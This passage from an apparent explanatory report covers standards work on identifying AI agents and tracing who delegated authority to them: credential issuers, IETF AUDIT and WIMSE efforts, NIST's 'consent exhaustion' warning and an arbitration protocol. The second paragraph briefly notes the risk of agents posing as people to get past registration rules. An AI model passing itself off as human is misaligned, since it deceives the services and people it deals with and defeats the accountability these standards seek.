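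To limit a registry's power, several issuers could compete, and agents could carry signed credentials that services check for themselves. The issuer then doesn't learn which services the agent uses. But a service that never contacts the issuer could keep accepting a cancelled credential, so these credentials should expire quickly.

Services can refuse unregistered agents. This works against agents that identify themselves as agents, but a stricter rule gives others more reason to pose as people, which Fiske considers one of the biggest risks. A World Wide Web Consortium group that develops digital credentials has banned non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message comes from an identifiable person, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). To enforce such a ban reliably, a site would have to verify its human users too, which extends the privacy problem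 to people who don't use agents.

### Standards work after the November 2026 IETF meeting

The IETF is only beginning to consider how to trace delegation between agents. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposed a "birds of a feather" session, an exploratory meeting that can lead to a working group. The aim was to let companies reconstruct who initiated an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised design in September, and Flanagan reports that a session on AUDIT took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. Such sessions don't adopt standards, and the September design is an individual proposal with no formal standing.

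Flanagan also describes a joint meeting of two existing groups. One maintains OAuth, the standard behind many of the permissions people give to apps, and the other, WIMSE, works on identities for running programs. They discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. If it refers only to the software, the billing program can tell that a request came from the developer's harness, but not that it came from B. According to the IETF notes from July, WIMSE was revising a format that ties a running program's identity to a key, and hoped to finish it before the November meeting.

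NIST is at an earlier stage. It received about 650 responses to its paper on agent identity and is now looking for basic requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated authority to them. It also warns of "consent exhaustion", in which people get so many approval requests that they stop paying attention. This would undermine delegation chains, because the developer's valid signature is little evidence of what she intended if she approves everything.

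The American Arbitration Association is working on what happens after a transaction goes wrong. Its Legal Context Protocol lets agents find and verify the terms of a deal, the law that governs it and the procedure for disputes. A customer of the billing program could use it to learn where to bring a claim, but could recover money only if the program had a principal able to pay.
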